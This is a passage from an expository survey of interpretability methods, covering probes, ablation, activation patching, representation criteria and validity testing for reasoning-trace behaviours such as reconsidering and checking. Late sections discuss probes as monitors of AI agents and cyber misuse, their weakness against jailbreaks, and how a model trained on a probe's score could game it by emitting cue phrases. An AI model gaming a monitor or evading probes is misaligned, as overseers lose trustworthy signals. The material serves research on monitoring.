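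Yuan and colleagues' results suggest only that these four ways of using the probe brought little or no benefit to two models. It is still unclear whether the models use the signal.

### Backup pathways can hide a real role

When removal changes nothing, the model may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, and some later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had added 10 points to the right word's score would lower that score by only about 3.

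Removed information can also return. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The removal takes out only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. If a model reasons in writing and has written "that can't be right", it can also use those words when it generates later tokens, even if a researcher has removed every internal sign of doubt.

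Removing a direction in only one place can make its role look much smaller than it is. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it at one layer and one token to its usual value for requests the model answers lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

### Patching can activate a dormant pathway

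Interventions can also make an unused direction look important. Activation patching normally replaces the whole output of some part of a model. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the output of one layer, and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that layer probably carries information about the landmark. To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

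h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

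Suppose the network runs on x = 1, giving (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although neither of the two units the patch changed carries the input to the output in a normal run. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to change the second unit, which is normally dormant.

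Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence described one named person giving something to another and stopped before the recipient's name, which the model had to supply. Patching a single direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, even though patching all of that layer's hidden activations didn't weaken it. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output.

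Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this diagnosis would also rule out good directions. The third unit in the small network obviously carries the signal, but it loses 80% of its effect under the same treatment. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same. Despite both objections, a patch can still succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use.

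Most probes read the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. In GPT-2, patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the model's preference, and the patch kept most of its effect when they left out the inactive part of the direction.

### Reading what a model knows

Steering with unusually large values can also change behaviour through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li examined a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues had found to be active on the names of things the model knows little about. With strong steering, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown things, up from 33%. When they raised the feature only to a high value that occurs naturally, the share changed by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

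They then swapped the values along the direction between matched questions about known and unknown things. Installing the value from an unknown thing tests whether the direction is sufficient to make the model decline to answer, and removing that value tests whether the direction is necessary. They express each effect as a fraction of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. For a difference-of-means direction in Llama 3.1 8B, installation produced 0.89 of the difference, but removal eliminated only 0.07. For the same kind of direction in Gemma, the figures were 0.27 and 0.61. A direction can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Backup pathways may explain why removal had little effect in Llama.

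In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026 workshop), Vicentino looked for a similar feature in a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model. The best feature separated known from unknown things with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary linear probe. But steering with that feature didn't make the model better at declining when it should and answering when it could.

Removing 200 features together had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing random sets. When Vicentino had the answers checked, wrong answers about known things had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to none. The removal had made the model invent more, so the large effect does not prove that the model uses these features to judge what it knows. The 8% success rate on supposedly known things also left little room to see an improvement or a decline.

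Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same problem with a probe for truth in a 9-billion-parameter model. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the answer changed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%.

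The model still answered "true" or "false" every time without the features, so removing them hadn't simply broken it. The features did affect its answers. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", but accuracy didn't rise.

### A removal test for checking

A removal test for checking needs an outcome that doesn't depend on cue words. A researcher could insert a wrong result, such as "17 × 6 is 112", into a model's reasoning trace and count how often the model corrects it. The researcher would then remove the probe's direction at every layer and every token after the mistake, using a separate probe for each layer. Setting the activation's component along that direction to its value in a matched passage without checking would be better than setting it to zero, because zero may never occur naturally.

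Suppose the model normally corrects 60% of the planted mistakes. If removing the checking directions lowers this to 20%, while removing random directions lowers it only to 57% and removing deduction directions only to 55%, the model probably uses the checking directions to catch mistakes. It should also still solve problems without planted mistakes about as well as before, since otherwise the removal may have damaged its arithmetic.

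If the model still corrects 58% of mistakes, the researcher should train new probes on the altered activations. If these detect checking as accurately as before, the removal failed, and the model may still be using the information in another form. If they can't detect it, the model can evidently correct mistakes without anything a linear probe can detect as checking.

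## What a successful probe entitles one to say

If a probe for checking passed a removal test, this would show that the model depends on whatever the probe detects. A researcher would still need a reason to call that a representation of checking rather than of doubt or difficulty. Philosophers have proposed criteria for such claims, and psychologists have methods for testing whether a score measures what its name suggests.

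### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

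A probe that predicts reconsidering in new traces meets the information criterion. Its success is stronger evidence about what the model computes when the label is hard to compute. If a linear probe could read the solution to a difficult scheduling problem from a model's activations, the model must have done nearly all the computation needed to solve it, because the probe itself computes very little. Most labels for reconsidering are much easier to compute, because counting a few words predicts them fairly well.

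Harding describes an ideal removal experiment for the use criterion. The removal makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties unchanged, and worsens the model's output in an expected way. Suppose a model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular. The model should then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switched to "was", the output would be worse, but that wouldn't show that the model had used information about number.

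A model that has lost information about reconsidering should leave more mistakes uncorrected, not just write "wait" less often. No experiment can include every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree.

A clean removal result still doesn't show what the model does with the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the disruption doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song.

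### Could a model misrepresent that it is reconsidering?

When a probe gives a high score to a sentence that contains no reconsidering, either the probe or the model may be wrong. Harding's third criterion concerns errors by the model, in which later layers process an activation as though the input had a property that it lacks. To test for such an error, a researcher corrects the activation without changing anything else and checks whether the output improves as expected.

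Suppose a model working on the egg problem first answers 107 and then changes its answer to 97, but the activation keeps the value typical of an unrevised answer. A few lines later, the model uses 107 to work out a price. If setting the activation to the value it usually has after a revision makes the model use 97 instead, the activation had misrepresented what happened. The opposite error would occur if a model had confirmed 97 but kept trying alternatives because its activation had the value typical of an answer under revision.

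Some directions couldn't be wrong in this way. Steering along a backtracking direction makes a model backtrack, so a high value may help to start the backtracking. If it does, then a high value that isn't followed by backtracking has failed to cause it, but hasn't misrepresented what the model is doing. A probe could read such a direction accurately, and the model could depend on it, without anything in the model representing *that* it is backtracking.

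It can also be unclear what counts as an error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on interpretability, uses an old philosophical example in which a person's "horse" signal responds to horses and also to cows seen at night. The signal might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow at night" and always be right. We can't tell from correlations which reading is correct, or whether a direction that responds to both real and empty reconsidering means "reconsidering" or "text that sounds like reconsidering".

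In the dialogue, whether a signal is mistaken depends on what the signal is for. A heart that stops has malfunctioned because hearts were selected for pumping blood. Similarly, a direction's response to an empty "let me reconsider" is an error if training strengthened the direction because it led to corrected mistakes, but correct if training strengthened it because it helped the model predict hesitant prose. One commenter would look instead at what the observer expects next, so the horse signal is mistaken if the person then expects to see a horse by torchlight. This is easier to test in a language model, where researchers could check whether a high value makes the model's later layers give more probability to a different answer.

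Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions similar to Harding's information and use conditions but leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. The standards are meant for internal representations that mark a sentence as true or false, and a representation can meet them to varying degrees. Reconsidering is an activity, not a belief, but a model might have something like a belief that its current answer is under revision. The last column applies the standards to a probe for that belief-like state.

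| Standard | For a belief | For a probe for reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | High scores on clear revisions, low scores where the model clearly keeps its answer |
| Coherence | Consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines sentences | "I take that back" and "that was wrong, so I'll drop it" score alike, and "I see no reason to reconsider" scores low |
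| Uniformity | The same representation, read in the same way, in every subject | One direction and one threshold work for arithmetic, history and computer code |
| Use | Guides what the model writes | Changing the value changes whether the model keeps its answer |

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why accuracy isn't enough with an example from their earlier work. Probes for truth scored over 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even if the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. On any set of well-settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones that most scientists accept. In reasoning traces, revisions coincide with hesitant phrases in much the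 same way.

Requiring uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track its revisions one way in arithmetic and another way in code. A probe trained on arithmetic would then not work on code, even though the model tracks its revisions in both. Yuan and colleagues' error probes would fail this requirement, because they did little better than guessing on science questions after training on mathematics.

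*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a probe for truth against such a list. The criteria included correlation with the labels, generalisation to other subjects and manipulation of the model, and the paper reports that the probe met them.

### Do different measures of a behaviour agree?

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure traits they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or honesty. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that establishing this takes two kinds of evidence. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They reasoned that every score reflects both the trait and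 the method used to measure it. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate the pupil highly on both courtesy and honesty, so the two ratings agree even if the traits are unrelated.

A researcher can separate traits from methods by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating all the measures with each other. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for reconsidering and checking in a few hundred reasoning traces of similar length. The keyword measures count phrases from two lists, and the probe measures are the average scores of two probes trained on those keyword labels. The answer measure of reconsidering is how often the model's answer changes under forced answering. The answer measure of checking is how often the model's answer changes back after the researcher plants wrong results in the trace.

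| | Reconsidering: keywords | Checking: keywords | Reconsidering: probe | Checking: probe | Reconsidering: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking: keywords | 0.60 | | | | |
| Reconsidering: probe | **0.70** | 0.55 | | | |
| Checking: probe | 0.50 | **0.68** | 0.75 | | |
| Reconsidering: answers | **0.25** | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.28 | |
| Checking: answers | 0.15 | **0.22** | 0.24 | **0.33** | 0.20 |

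The bold figures compare two measures of the same behaviour, so they should be well above zero. For reconsidering, the high correlation of 0.70 between keywords and probe is weak evidence of validity, because the probe learned from the keywords. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and require agreement between independent methods for validity. The probe and the answer changes are more independent of each other, and their correlation is only 0.30.

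Each bold figure should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither behaviour nor method. The correlation of 0.30 between the probe for reconsidering and changes of answer barely does, since the probe for checking predicts changes of answer almost as well (0.28).

A harder requirement is that a measure correlate more with other measures of the same behaviour than with measures of other behaviours made by the same method. The probes clearly fail this requirement, because the probe for reconsidering correlates more with the probe for checking (0.75) than with any other measure in the table. Both probes probably respond to something shared, such as hesitant writing. The two behaviours seem to be only weakly related, since the answer measures correlate at 0.20. Campbell and Fiske's remaining rule, that the traits should be related in the same pattern under every method, can't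 be tested without a third behaviour.

Real tests have failed in this way. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a well-known test of social intelligence. The part on sense of humour correlated 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of the same test, but 0.48 with a general comprehension test. They concluded that the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate trait.

In the experiments behind his warning about decodability, Klein applied the discriminant half of this approach to probes in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. One set of probes was trained to predict whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested these probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. Among the probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, changing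 the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service in one model, and by 25–63% in the other. Across the settings Klein tested, more accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the irrelevant property and sometimes less, so a high AUROC didn't identify the better measure.

A partial remedy was to choose the probe that did best on reviews where the two opinions conflicted, instead of on all reviews. In the first model, this reduced the average shift from 69% to 54% and lowered the AUROC by only 0.012. For reconsidering, this would mean choosing the probe that did best on revisions without "wait" and uses of "wait" without a revision.

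### From an active direction back to a behaviour

A direction that becomes active whenever a model checks its work may also become active for other reasons. Researchers who see it become active in a new trace therefore can't conclude from that alone that the model is checking.

Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. Poldrack (2006) pointed out in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that it is a logical fallacy but can still provide evidence, depending on how specific the activity is to the process. He searched a database of brain scans for activity around Broca's area, a region associated with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). Activity there was therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, which by a common convention is weak evidence. Seeing it would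 raise the probability that language was involved from 50% to 69%.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a direction named after one behaviour. Neuroscientists used to take activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of conflict between competing responses, until other studies found that physical and mental effort also activate it. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes this case, but also argues that rejecting every reverse inference is too pessimistic. The inference is stronger when there is better evidence that few other things activate the region. For a checking direction, researchers would need to compare its values during checking with its values during deduction, restating the question, expressing doubt and writing about someone else's checking, rather than with its values on ordinary text alone.

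Some researchers choose a more modest name for what their probe detects. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a probe that separates coherent from incoherent statements. It does not conclude that the model represents impossibility, because the model's errors suggested that it represents something broader, roughly that a statement "resists an ordinary coherent reading".

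### Why most alarms can be false

Reverse inference is especially unreliable for rare behaviours. Suppose that 2% of sentences backtrack, and that a probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sentences:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not backtracking | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are true, or about 27%. The probe itself is good, since it is 18 times as likely to flag a backtracking sentence as any other, and its AUROC is about 0.98 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. But other sentences outnumber backtracking ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. On a test set where half of the sentences backtrack, 95% of the same probe's alarms would be true, so precision measured on balanced data overstates the probe's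 precision on ordinary traces.

With the same bell curves, raising the threshold until the probe flags only 0.5% of other sentences would make about 72% of the alarms true, but the probe would then catch 64% of the backtracking instead of 90%. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are, which the AUROC doesn't measure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring AI agents, and mentions a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that can make an agent less successful when someone acts on its warnings.

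### Useful whatever it represents

A smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire, because the two usually occur together in homes. A defender of probes can make the same argument for a backtracking probe that depends partly on the word "wait". On this view, the probe does its job if it predicts backtracking well where people use it, its errors are known and acceptable, and it costs less than the alternatives. Demanding that it also represent reconsidering in a philosopher's sense would confuse engineering with psychology. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should measure progress by results on practical tasks.

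Experience supports much of this. Zhang and colleagues' correctness probe cut a model's token use by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy, although it may have partly detected problem difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found probes a cost-effective way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes can also work when positive examples are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with as few as one to ten and found that adding many negative examples generally helped.

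The defence holds when the model and the kind of text stay the same, nobody has a reason to change the cue, and someone keeps checking the results. Checking the flagged sentences takes little work, since labelling 100 of the 670 above would give the share that backtrack to within about nine percentage points. Finding the backtracking sentences that the probe misses is much harder, because there are only 20 among the 9,330 unflagged sentences, and a reader would go through hundreds to find one.

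The probe must also outperform simpler methods. If it responds only to the word "wait", a text search will find the same passages without access to the model's activations.

A cue that was reliable in one setting can fail in another without warning. The Gemini probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones, which are common in practice, and improved designs didn't fully solve the problem for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) or long conversations. A developer who knows what a probe responds to can predict which changes will break it, but with only a few training examples, the developer may have no way to find out. If 85% of backtracking sentences contain "wait", there is a 44% chance that five randomly chosen examples all contain it, and in that case nothing in the positive examples distinguishes the word from the behaviour.

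The defence is weakest when someone trains a model on the probe's score. If developers use a probe that responds to "wait, let me check" to reward a model for checking its work, the model can earn the reward by writing the phrase more often. The training would destroy the correlation that made the probe useful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open how robust its probes would be to models that try to evade them, particularly if developers optimise for the scores.

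Accurate prediction is enough when a probe is used only to decide when to stop a trace, but it does not justify a claim about how the model works. A report that a model reconsidered its answer before giving dangerous advice is an explanation of the model's behaviour, and needs evidence that the probe responds to reconsidering in particular.

### Why a failed linear probe doesn't show absence

A probe that scores at chance shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples at this layer, didn't find the behaviour. Harding, following Pimentel and colleagues, explains that a probe's performance sets only a minimum for how much information the activations contain.

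Suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often when a model is checking, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often when it isn't. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers identifies checking perfectly, and later layers of the model could easily compute something equivalent.

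A linear probe could miss checking if the model used one direction for it but reversed that direction between subjects, a possibility that Herrmann and Levinstein mention for truth. For example, a high value might mean checking in mathematics and no checking in history. A linear probe trained on both subjects would then find nothing, although a separate probe for each subject would succeed. A probe may also fail because the labels are wrong, the training set is too small, or the behaviour can be read only from tokens the probe did not use.

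Researchers can still make a negative result informative by trying several layers, more flexible probes and larger training sets, and by showing that the same procedure detects another, equally rare behaviour. If it detects deduction with an AUROC of 0.9 from 200 examples but gets only 0.52 for checking, they can reasonably conclude that checking is harder to detect from those activations. This doesn't show that the information is missing, because the activations contain whatever a reader could find in the trace.
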